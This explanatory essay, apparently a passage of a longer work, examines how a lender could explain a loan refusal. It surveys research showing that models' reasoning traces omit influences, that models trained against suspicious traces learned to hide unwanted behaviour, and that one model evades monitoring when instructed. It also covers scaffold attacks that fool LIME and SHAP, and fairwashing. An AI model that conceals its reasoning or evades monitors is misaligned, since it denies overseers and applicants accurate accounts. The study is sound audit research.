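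LIME and a version of SHAP, however, agreed closely on images when both treated regions of the picture as features. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolved disagreements between methods, in 86% of responses they described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know.

More recent work supports part of this finding but does not repeat the experiment. On their loan data, Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. The rankings were averaged over 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME, so the difference in samples may explain some of the disagreement. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examines a narrower problem, in which repeated runs of a single method on the same question give different explanations.

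*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) disputes the usual interpretation of disagreement between methods. Many methods calculate different quantities, so we should expect them to disagree, and a disagreement is informative only if they use the same baseline and other settings. The two-cause example supports this objection, since one half and one fifth are correct answers to different questions. But the lender decides which question to answer, and the applicant sees only the result.

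Agreement between explanation methods wouldn't prove that their explanations are faithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train a model that lets developers control how much the methods disagree. A lender could therefore deliberately train a model to produce matching explanations.

### The case against post-hoc explanations

Bordt and colleagues' conclusion that post-hoc explanations fail between opponents rests on a chain of premises:

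1. People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. An explanation serves these purposes only if it is true.
2. The lender's interests oppose the applicant's, and it may deal with her only once, so it has little to lose if she later stops trusting it.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Even an expert with full access can only summarise it, and every summary depends on what the expert chooses to measure.
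4. The lender makes these choices. It selects the explanation method, the settings, the model and the reference data with which the method compares the applicant.
5. An examiner cannot show that a reasonable choice was wrong, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.
6. An examiner who can run the model on chosen inputs can test it directly for discrimination and no longer needs the lender's explanations.

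Bordt and colleagues support the fourth premise with several experiments. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. On a credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. In a constructed example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to the whole population shifted almost all the attribution from one feature to the other. These differences can arise without cheating, but a lender could also build a model specifically to fool an explanation method.

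The third premise is easy to overextend, because someone can still give a false reason for a decision that has no single true one. Under the two-cause rule, neither income nor missed payments is *the* reason, but the statement "with 2,600 euros you would have received the loan" is false, and running the model once shows this. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner can check whether an explanation is consistent with the model. A counterfactual is easy to check because it specifies an input and a result. "Income counted for 50%" is much harder to check unless the lender also states the method, the baseline and the other settings.

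The claim that explanations become redundant is convincing for a regulator who wants to know whether the lender disadvantages mothers, because the regulator would learn more by testing the model on many applications than by collecting letters. The claim is less convincing for the applicant, who can't run the model and wants to know what to change. If the regulator has access to the model, it can check her letter for her.

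The lender could also commit to a method and its settings before it receives any applications. This would stop it from choosing a new method for each letter, but it could still pick the method that generally suits it best.

### How many decisions an audit needs

Applicants might try to check the lender without access to its model by pooling their letters. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many letters this would take. Their analysis treats a local explanation as a simple rule together with the region of similar cases to which it applies. The auditor receives randomly selected cases, along with the model's decisions and the explanations, and estimates how often a rule contradicts the model by more than a chosen amount within its region.

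The result depends on the locality, λ, which is the share of all applicants who fall into the smallest region. Let ε be the larger of the two margins of error the auditor will tolerate, and let c₀ and c₁ be constants. For any auditing method, some model and set of explanations exist for which the estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third if the number of cases is no more than:

c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

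When ε is small, this grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an auditing method for which a number of that order is enough. If the smallest region contains one applicant in five, about 200 letters in a pool of 1,000 will belong to people in that region. If it contains one in a million, the only one will probably be the letter the auditor wants to check.

The region an explanation covers can become extremely small when a model uses many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres and the model treats the middle sphere differently from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either contradicts the model on at least one sixth of its region or covers no more than 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that maximum coverage is less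 than one case in a billion. Credit data do not lie on spheres, so this figure illustrates the problem but does not estimate its size for a real lender.

The theorem does not cover Shapley values, which come without a region or a rule. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that Anchors, a method that looks for simple rules covering as many cases as possible, can give auditable explanations for tables with few features. The theorem also assumes that the auditor cannot choose which cases to examine. A regulator that can choose its own inputs could test many artificial applicants inside one small region, so the result is a good argument for giving regulators access to the model.

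Even a successful audit of this kind may miss a misleading letter. Suppose the lender tells the applicant, "We refuse everyone who earns less than 2,000 euros." Under the two-cause rule this is true in every case, so it would pass no matter how many letters were checked, even though it leaves out her missed payments. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore regard passing their audit as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

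### Models simple enough to explain themselves

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and others who make high-stakes decisions should avoid the problem by using models that people can understand directly. If the lender published the two-cause rule, the applicant could compare her figures with both limits and see what the letter had left out, without needing LIME, SHAP or a thousand other letters.

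One objection to using simple models is that they may be less accurate. On Pratama and Tseng's test data, logistic regression, a comparatively simple model, wrongly classified 570 of 5,095 reliable borrowers as likely to default. Their combination of five models misclassified only 40, and also missed fewer actual defaults (364 against 473). A lender that refused everyone classified as a likely defaulter would turn away another 530 reliable borrowers if it used the simple model, a serious harm to weigh against a clearer explanation. But logistic regression was the only simple model in the comparison, and other kinds that Krishna and colleagues list, including decision trees and rule lists, might have done better.

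Jacovi and Goldberg reply to Rudin that "inherently interpretable" is a claim someone has to verify. Attention mechanisms weight the words a language model processes, and researchers had described them as inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful explanations. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism doesn't apply to simple models, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested such models where the parties have opposing interests.

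Even with a simple model, the lender can choose which true reason to send. If the lender publishes the model, the applicant can check that choice, provided she also understands the inputs. If the rule were "refuse anyone with a loan grade below C", she could easily understand it and still not know that her missed payments had lowered her grade.

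## Explanations written by language models

Unlike a two-line lending rule, a language model is too large to print in a letter. But it can write about its own decisions in sentences that any applicant understands, so a lender may be tempted to offer the regulator that writing as the explanation.

In this version of the loan case, the loan officer uses an assistant built on a commercial language model. The assistant reads application 4711 and the applicant's bank statements, recommends a refusal and drafts the letter, and the officer approves both. When the regulator asks for the reasons, the lender sends a page headed "AI reasoning", containing a review of the applicant's income and the conclusion that it is too low.

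### Trace, summary or justification?

The page could be any of three texts:

- the reasoning trace, which the model wrote before it gave its recommendation;
- a summary of the trace, which the model's supplier provides in place of the original;
- a justification that the officer requested after the decision, by typing "Why did you recommend a refusal?"

The justification is a post-hoc explanation and has the weakest connection to the decision, because the model produces it in a new run with the earlier conversation as input. In the multi-step conversation that OpenAI's *Reasoning models* uses as an example, the system discards the reasoning trace after each step, so the model cannot use it when writing the justification. A competitor's model could produce an equally fluent answer from the same conversation.

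OpenAI's guide for companies that build products on its GPT models also states that OpenAI does not expose the raw trace. Customers can request a summary and receive an encrypted copy of the trace to send back with later requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the readable text it returns as a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". In October 2025, Anthropic explained that a different model writes the summary and that the model doing the reasoning does not receive it. At that time, customers who needed the full trace of a Claude 4 model had to contact the sales team, which Anthropic expected to be rare.

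The lender has more choice with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. One such family is OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass the models' full trace on to users.

| Text | Commercial model from OpenAI or Anthropic | Open-weight model on the lender's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Encrypted copy only | Yes, in full |
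| Supplier's summary | Yes, usually on request | No, unless the lender has one written |
| Justification after the decision | Yes | Yes |

A lender that uses one of these commercial models and sends the regulator "the AI's reasoning" is therefore almost certainly sending a summary or a justification. The lender may not even have a summary if nobody requested one in April. OpenAI omits summaries by default, and so does Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. Even requested summaries may be missing. In a 2025 forum post, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, an OpenAI customer said that more than 90% of the summaries they requested came back empty.

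Anthropic stores its encrypted copy of the reasoning in a field called "signature", which could mislead a regulator. According to *Thinking encryption*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, the field is used to verify that Claude generated the reasoning when a customer sends it back. The regulator can't read the copy, but it could be worth keeping because the supplier might later decrypt it for a court, if the supplier still has the key and agrees to do so. The lender would be wise to settle both conditions in the purchase contract.

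OpenAI also reports how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model used for reasoning. If that count is zero for application 4711, the model wrote no trace, and the page headed "AI reasoning" must have come from another source.

### Adding a cue and counting the mentions

Even a complete trace may leave out what influenced the model. To test for this, researchers add a cue to a question, check whether the answer changes, and then look for the cue in the trace:

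acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose trace acknowledges the cue / all changed answers

A regulator could try this on the loan assistant by taking 200 applications that the assistant would approve and adding one line to each: "The branch manager would refuse this one." If the assistant now refuses 40 of them and 14 of those traces mention the manager's view, the rate is 14/40, or 35%. The other 160 applications don't count, because the cue had no visible effect on them. The regulator should also run the original applications several times, because a model may change its recommendation by chance, and the trace would then look unfaithful for not mentioning a cue that had no effect.

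*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts one version, in which the correct answer to the multiple-choice questions in a prompt always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

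Those models wrote out steps because the prompt asked for them. Later "reasoning models" learned in training to write long traces, which might have made the traces more reliable. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding six types of hint to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and traces from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, 39% of the time. The traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a regulator should not take length as evidence that a trace reports what influenced the answer.

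The Anthropic researchers also trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the models used the hints more, but their traces showed that they had used them less than 2% of the time. General training for correct answers raised that rate modestly at first and then stopped helping.

Young repeated the hint experiment on a much larger scale, with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relationship to their size. That is considerably better than the Anthropic result, but the figures for DeepSeek-R1 show how much depends on the experimenter:

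| Study | DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|
| Chen, Benton and colleagues | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, another 2025 study | 59% |
| Young, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young, with keyword rules and a panel of three models | 94.8% |

Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, which may have made the models more likely to mention them, and DeepSeek-R1 may have changed between the studies. But the last two rows come from the same traces, so neither difference can explain the gap between them. The keyword rules accepted any mention of a hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. For hints that quoted a professor's opinion, the rate was 97.3% under the keyword method and 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge.

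An AI loan assistant might write, "The manager leans towards refusal, but I will assess the file independently," and then refuse an application it would otherwise have approved. A keyword search would count this statement as an honest disclosure. An acknowledgement rate in a compliance report therefore means little unless the lender also supplies the wording of the cue given to the assistant and the rule for counting acknowledgements.

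Under the stricter judge, the type of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data in the question contain the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The hints that models acknowledged least often have counterparts in a loan file, such as a note of an earlier refusal or the loan officer's own opinion. The percentages come from exam questions and may not apply to lending, but a regulator could reasonably test these two cues first.

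Young also ran separate keyword searches for mentions of the hint in the traces and in the final answers. On average, about 87.5% of traces mentioned it, but only about 28.6% of answers did. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of traces and in none of its answers. Keyword counts are rough, as the professor example shows, but a gap of almost 60 percentage points is hard to dismiss. This is a problem for the loan applicant, because her letter comes from the answer, and with a commercial model the lender has no readable trace to compare it with.

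*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) also reports systematic underreporting of hints in more than 9,000 test cases. Models may be more likely to omit helpful hints than harmful ones. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

### The reasons a model cites and the facts that move it

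To check whether the model correctly described how facts already in the file influenced it, the regulator needs a test other than planted cues. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) changes those facts one at a time. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, citing skills, character and age. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the woman again, now the older candidate, in 70% of trials. Its explanations never mentioned gender in either version.

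To measure such mismatches, Matton and colleagues calculate two values for each concept C in a question x, such as a candidate's gender or age. The causal effect shows how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes:

CE(x, C) = average over other values c′ of D( P(answer | x with c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. EE is the share of explanations that cite the concept as a reason, averaged over the original question and its altered versions. The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation between CE and EE across all its concepts. The score approaches 1 if the model mainly cites concepts that affect its answers, and falls below zero if it mainly cites concepts that don't.

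For example, the assistant might recommend refusing application 4711 in 90% of runs on the original file (the figure is invented).

| Fact changed | Refusals after the change | Causal effect | Explanations citing the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, from three to one | 20% | 1.36 | 10% |
| Income, from 1,900 to 2,600 euros | 85% | 0.01 | 95% |
| Length of employment, from two to ten years | 90% | 0 | 30% |

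The value for missed payments is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36. The correlation between the last two columns is −0.68, so the assistant's explanations direct the applicant away from the fact that caused her rejection.

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams:

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
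|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With so few questions, the margins of uncertainty overlap widely, so the table doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 was the most faithful. All three models are also old. The individual cases are more informative than the averages. In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude's answer depended most on her mental state on arrival, but its explanations never mentioned that. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

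Another question described a rich man and a low-income man and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose and gave the question's ambiguity as its reason. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o frequently chose one of the men. Matton and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety training, which the explanations didn't mention. An omission therefore doesn't always hide a prejudice, and the regulator can't tell from a low score alone what has gone wrong.

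The method suits an outside examiner because it needs only inputs and outputs, not the trace or the model's internals. But like other tests that change one fact at a time, it can miss both causes under the two-cause rule.

In another 2025 Anthropic study, of a much simpler task, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and compared this with the model's own account. According to Barez and colleagues, the model combined ordinary calculation with something like a look-up table, including a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

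That description is a justification requested afterwards, so it is little evidence about traces. It also describes a valid way to calculate 95, so nobody could have caught the error by checking the arithmetic. Nor does the explanation show any sign of intent to deceive. A model trained on many accounts of how people add can produce one of them whether or not it matches the model's own processing. The loan assistant was presumably trained on many explanations of loan refusals, so the same may be true of its explanations.

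### Is a reasoning trace an explanation?

Barez and colleagues conclude from such findings that a trace alone is not a sufficient explanation. They require that its steps be sound and affect the conclusion, and that the trace include everything relevant that influenced the conclusion. Hint experiments show that traces can omit an influence. Other studies found traces with steps that could not have led to the answer. In one example, a model gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 in the next step without noting the correction, so anyone following the written steps would reach a different result.

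Barez and colleagues suspect that a model's written reasoning, or trace, gives an incomplete account of how it reached its answer partly because language models process information along many paths at once. A trace is a single line of sentences, so at best it describes one path among several. A model may also reach the same answer by more than one route, so if a researcher deletes a step and the answer stays the same, another route may have produced it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

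An earlier study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), directly tested whether models rely on their reasoning traces by inserting mistakes into the traces or paraphrasing them, then checking whether the answers changed. Models relied heavily on the trace in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others, and larger models produced less faithful traces on most of the tasks. A supplier's general statement about a model's traces is therefore of limited use to the regulator, who needs results for loan applications.

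Requiring the steps to be sound is questionable in an audit. If the assistant wrote, "She receives parental benefit, so she is unreliable," and refused her for that reason, the step would be unsound, but the trace would be accurate and the regulator would learn what it needed to know. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, which doesn't require sound reasoning, fits the regulator's task better.

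Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the demand for completeness. They argue that any short text about a complicated process leaves things out, so a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In their hint experiment on three small models, at least 80% of traces did not mention the hint. But when they applied other tests to those traces, they judged many of them faithful, including more than half for some models.

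They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the trace, by combining inputs and traces from different runs. With invented figures for the loan assistant and the manager's note, the calculation looks like this:

| Input | Trace | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | Written without the note | 20% |
| With the note | Written without the note | 35% |
| Without the note | Written with the note | 60% |

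The note's direct effect is 35 − 20 = 15 percentage points, and its indirect effect through the trace is 60 − 20 = 40. A trace could have this indirect effect without mentioning the manager, for example by emphasizing every weakness in the file. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of this kind in all three models when the hint quoted a professor, so the traces influenced the models' decisions.

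This is a good argument against dismissing traces as pure invention, but it doesn't help the applicant much. She would read a list of weaknesses in her file, all of which may have affected the decision, and still not learn that the manager's opinion was decisive.

Zaman and Srivastava further found that models mention hints more often if they get several attempts. With the professor's opinion as the hint, one model's chance of producing at least one trace that mentioned it rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50%, and for less conspicuous hints, extra attempts made little difference. In an audit, repeated attempts also create an opportunity for abuse, because a lender that generates 16 traces can keep the one that looks best. The regulator should ask how many there were. (The abstract of the version published in 2026 by Zaman and Srivastava adds reasoning models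 to the experiments.)

### When a model cannot do without written steps

Another argument for traces is that, on difficult tasks, they give a reader a good chance of seeing what the model is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and institutes make this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). A standard language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it writes the next word. If a task requires a longer series of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them again, much as a person uses paper for long division. On such tasks, the trace is part of the calculation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, makes a similar argument in a 2025 post, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*.

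Much of the disagreement with Barez and colleagues arises because readers use the trace for different purposes. Someone watching an AI agent for signs of sabotage needs only a warning, so a trace that often contains one is valuable even if it omits a great deal. Researchers call this property monitorability. An applicant needs the actual reasons for a particular decision, which is a much higher standard.

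The argument is also weaker for easy tasks, and a loan decision may be one. Under the two-term formula from earlier, the assistant only has to calculate 19 − 9 and compare the result with 15. A modern model can do this without writing anything, so its trace may play no part in the decision. But to add up a year's income from 400 bank transactions, the assistant would probably need to write down running totals, and if it counted the parental benefit as income, the trace would probably show it.

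The lender or the regulator can test whether the assistant needs its trace to decide applications. Some OpenAI models have a setting that turns reasoning off. If the assistant made the same recommendation on nearly all of 1,000 applications with reasoning on and off, it would not need its trace to decide them. The trace could still have influenced the recommendation on application 4711, because the model may be able to reach the same answer in more than one way. But the lender could no longer argue that the trace must be accurate because the decision depended on it.

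Traces may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor. OpenAI suggests that the weakness may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning, which would fit the argument of Korbak and colleagues. Even so, it could affect someone refused a loan on a simple calculation. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading traces.

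Changes in design could weaken the argument further. Astra uses looped Transformers, which let the model pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a word. The more a model can calculate this way, the fewer tasks will require written steps. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the design until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

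Researchers are also trying to train models to write more faithful traces. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these methods improve particular measures of faithfulness and may not improve others. For example, a model trained to mention planted hints might reliably mention a hint from a professor but still omit missed payments that affected its decision.

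### What a signed trace can prove

For the rest of the case, the lender uses an open-weight model, so it has the full trace. It signed the trace in April and registered it with an outside transparency service. In the trace, the assistant compares the applicant's income with her expenses, finds the income too low and recommends a refusal. The lender might offer the trace as proof of several claims.

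| Lender's claim | Value of the signed trace | What else the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| This text was on file in April | Strong evidence | The service's receipt and public key |
| The model wrote it before recommending a refusal | The lender's word | Evidence of which program ran, and when |
| The officer read it before she decided | Very little | A record of what she opened, and her own account |
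| The assistant recommended refusal because of low income | A claim to test | Repeated runs with a higher income |
| Parental benefit played no part | Almost none | Repeated runs without the benefit |

The last claim is the weakest because a trace can easily omit an influence. Even if the text doesn't mention parental benefit, the lender can't use that as evidence that the assistant ignored it. Traces are more useful when they contain something the lender would prefer to hide. If this one included "She may not return to work after her leave," the regulator would have good reason to investigate, and the lender would find it hard to disown a text it had signed. That sentence still wouldn't prove that the leave caused the refusal, since a model can mention a fact that has no effect on its answer. The regulator could check by removing the leave from the file and rerunning the application.

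Evidence of this kind could disappear once lenders know that regulators look for it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised models for suspicious traces. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing the unwanted behaviour. A lender could get a similar result more easily by instructing the assistant never to mention family circumstances. The regulator should therefore ask for the assistant's full instructions along with the trace, and treat any such instruction as a reason to test whether the forbidden topic affects decisions.

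The trace also explains only the assistant's recommendation. The loan officer made the decision, and she may have agreed for her own reasons or without reading anything the assistant wrote. The assistant's reasons are what matter if she accepts nearly every recommendation. If she often overrules it, the applicant can reasonably ask for the officer's own reasons, which are not in any record of the model's reasoning.

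The lender could avoid part of the problem by giving the model less to decide. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a small program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. In the loan case, the assistant would read the bank statements and fill in two numbers, 1,900 euros and three missed payments. The software would calculate a score of 10 and refuse the loan. The calculation would explain the score exactly, whatever the model wrote about it. The regulator would still have to check the two numbers against the bank statements, because the assistant might have misread the statements or left out the parental benefit.

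## Proving which model and explanation method were run

Every test so far assumes that the regulator is examining the model that refused application 4711, and that the lender ran its explanation method as described. A dishonest lender can break both assumptions. It can decide with one model and explain with another, a practice called model swapping. It can keep the model but adjust the explanation method, for instance by changing LIME's σ or drawing new random samples until income ranks first. It can also build a single model that discriminates against real applicants but appears fair whenever someone applies LIME or SHAP to it.

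### A model built to mislead LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP explain a decision by running the model on altered versions of the application. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that these altered versions are easy to tell from real ones. LIME adds random noise to every value, and no real applicant has 3.17 missed payments. Their model has three parts: a biased classifier f, a harmless classifier ψ, and a detector trained to distinguish real cases from altered ones. The combined model e, which they call a scaffold, follows this rule:

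e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Real applicants get the biased decision, while LIME and SHAP mostly end up describing the harmless classifier.

In one experiment, on the German credit dataset, the biased classifier decided by gender alone and the harmless one used loan instalments as a share of income. LIME ranked the instalment share first for 91% of the borrowers set aside for testing, and SHAP for 85%. The applicant in application 4711 would therefore get a letter giving a financial reason when the lender had refused her for being a woman. On data about criminal defendants in Florida, where the biased classifier used only race, the attack moved race out of first place in all of LIME's explanations and 84% of SHAP's.

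SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. The scaffold against LIME reproduced every biased decision, but the one against SHAP did so for only 80% of the borrowers in the German data. A scaffold built for LIME also failed against SHAP. Changing LIME's σ did not help the examiner, because the attack worked equally well at values from a fifth of the default to about a quarter above it.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) offers a defence that looks for the sudden change in behaviour between real and altered cases. The paper reports that the defence reduced the attack's effect on several datasets, more easily for SHAP than for LIME. The defence addresses only this weakness and does not constrain the lender's other choices.

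### Fairwashing

A lender can also leave its unfair model alone and give the regulator a fairer-looking imitation. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their program, LaundryML, searches for a short list of if-then rules that minimises:

(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λK

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the model give different answers. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. K is the number of rules, and λ sets the penalty for long lists. The lender chooses β, with values near 0 producing the rules that imitate the model most closely and values near 1 producing the rules that look fairest.

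On US census data, the original model's decisions showed a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. LaundryML found a rule list that reduced the gap to 5.8 points and still matched the model's decisions for 90.8% of people. For the defendants, it cut the racial gap from 17 points to 8 but matched the model in only 74.8% of cases, a rate low enough that an attentive examiner would question it.

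The results for individuals are more troubling. Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML on 2,634 women in the census data who had received the unfavourable answer and for whom similar cases showed a gap between the sexes. For every woman, LaundryML found rules that gave her the same answer and showed no gap among those similar cases.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that an examiner is unlikely to expose such rules by trying them on other people, because the rules agreed with the model about as well for people the attack had not targeted. They even agreed with other models. On Taiwanese credit card data, the rules halved the unfairness while agreeing with the model on at least 90% of people. The original gaps were only about one to four points, though, depending on the fairness measure. The census result, at least 92% agreement, is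 stronger evidence because the original gaps there reached 17 points.

According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, later work showed that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations. That work built specific attacks and did not prove that detection is always impossible. A regulator that measures the gap directly still needs unaltered data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows how an operator can alter the dataset it gives an auditor so that the decisions appear to meet a fairness measure. Log receipts from April would make this harder, because the lender could no longer replace the records it had registered.

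### How ExpProof works

In response to Bordt and colleagues' criticism of post-hoc explanations, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, try to take away some of the lender's opportunities to cheat. The lender commits to its model in advance. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that both the decision and the LIME explanation came from that model, without revealing the weights. For application 4711, the procedure would be:

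1. Before any applications arrive, the lender publishes commitments to the weights of model 3.2 and to a random number. The model's architecture is public, and the lender either publishes LIME's settings or commits to them.
2. The applicant sends her data and a random number of her own.
3. The lender adds the two random numbers and uses the sum as the key of a hash function, which generates 300 altered applications.
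4. The lender runs the model on the original application and all 300 altered ones.
5. It calculates LIME's coefficients and selects the five largest.
6. It sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof that it carried out these steps correctly with the committed values.

The two random numbers prevent the lender from redrawing the samples until it likes the result. In a small example with keys from 0 to 96, the lender commits to 58 and the applicant sends 71. The key is 32, the remainder when their sum, 129, is divided by 97. The lender did not know her number when it committed, so it could not choose 58 to produce a key that gave it convenient samples. This protection disappears if the lender's website picks the applicant's number.

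Step 5 would be expensive to prove directly, because LIME has to search for the best coefficients. Yadav and colleagues check the answer and skip the search, using a quantity called the duality gap. Suppose there were only one altered application and one feature, and LIME had to find the coefficient w that minimises:

L(w) = ½(w − 3)² + |w|

This problem has a companion function:

D(v) = −½v² − 3v, for v between −1 and 1.

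D cannot exceed L for any permitted v and w. So if the lender supplies a v and w for which D and L are almost equal, its w must be almost the best possible. D reaches its maximum of 2.5 at v = −1.

| Coefficient the lender claims | L(w) | D(−1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the exact solution | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2.1, the solution with a small error | 2.505 | 2.5 | 0.005 |
| 0, meaning that the feature had no effect | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

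With a tolerance of 0.01, the first two claims would pass and the third would fail. No other choice of v could make the false claim pass, because D cannot exceed 2.5. Some tolerance is necessary because proof systems work with whole numbers and have to round fractions. It also gives the lender a little freedom, perhaps enough to swap the ranks of two nearly tied features.

### What the experiments covered

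Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets, one on US incomes and two on credit, with 14 to 23 features per person. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 hidden units and fewer than 1,000 weights. They also tried small random forests of five or six decision trees. All the figures below are for 300 altered cases, with Gaussian noise and no distance weighting.

| Model and method | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
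|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

Across all the variants of standard LIME for neural networks, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify, and was no larger than 13 KB. A lender could realistically generate one for every refusal, and the applicant could check it on an ordinary computer.

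BorderLIME deals with applicants far from the pass mark. If the model refuses every altered version of an application, LIME has no difference in decisions to explain. BorderLIME moves away from the application in several directions until the decision changes, then explains the nearest point where that happened. Because that point represents an invented applicant, the lender ought to say in its letter that the explanation doesn't describe the real one.

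Faster software may shorten the time these proofs take. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports proving one run of a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters in about 14 seconds. The published time for ezkl, the library used in ExpProof, was 237 seconds. The figures come from separate benchmarks, so the seventeenfold difference is only a rough guide.

### Does the scaffold survive a commitment?

ExpProof prevents several of the tricks described above, but only those that depend on changing something after the lender has published its commitments.

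| What the lender does | Does ExpProof prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Explains the decision with another model | Yes |
| Redraws the random samples for one letter | Yes |
| Changes σ for one letter | Yes |
| Sends a fairwashed rule list in place of LIME's result | Yes |
| Chooses a σ before the first application that generally suits it | No |
| Commits to different models for different applicants | Only if they can compare the commitments |
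| Commits to a scaffold | No |

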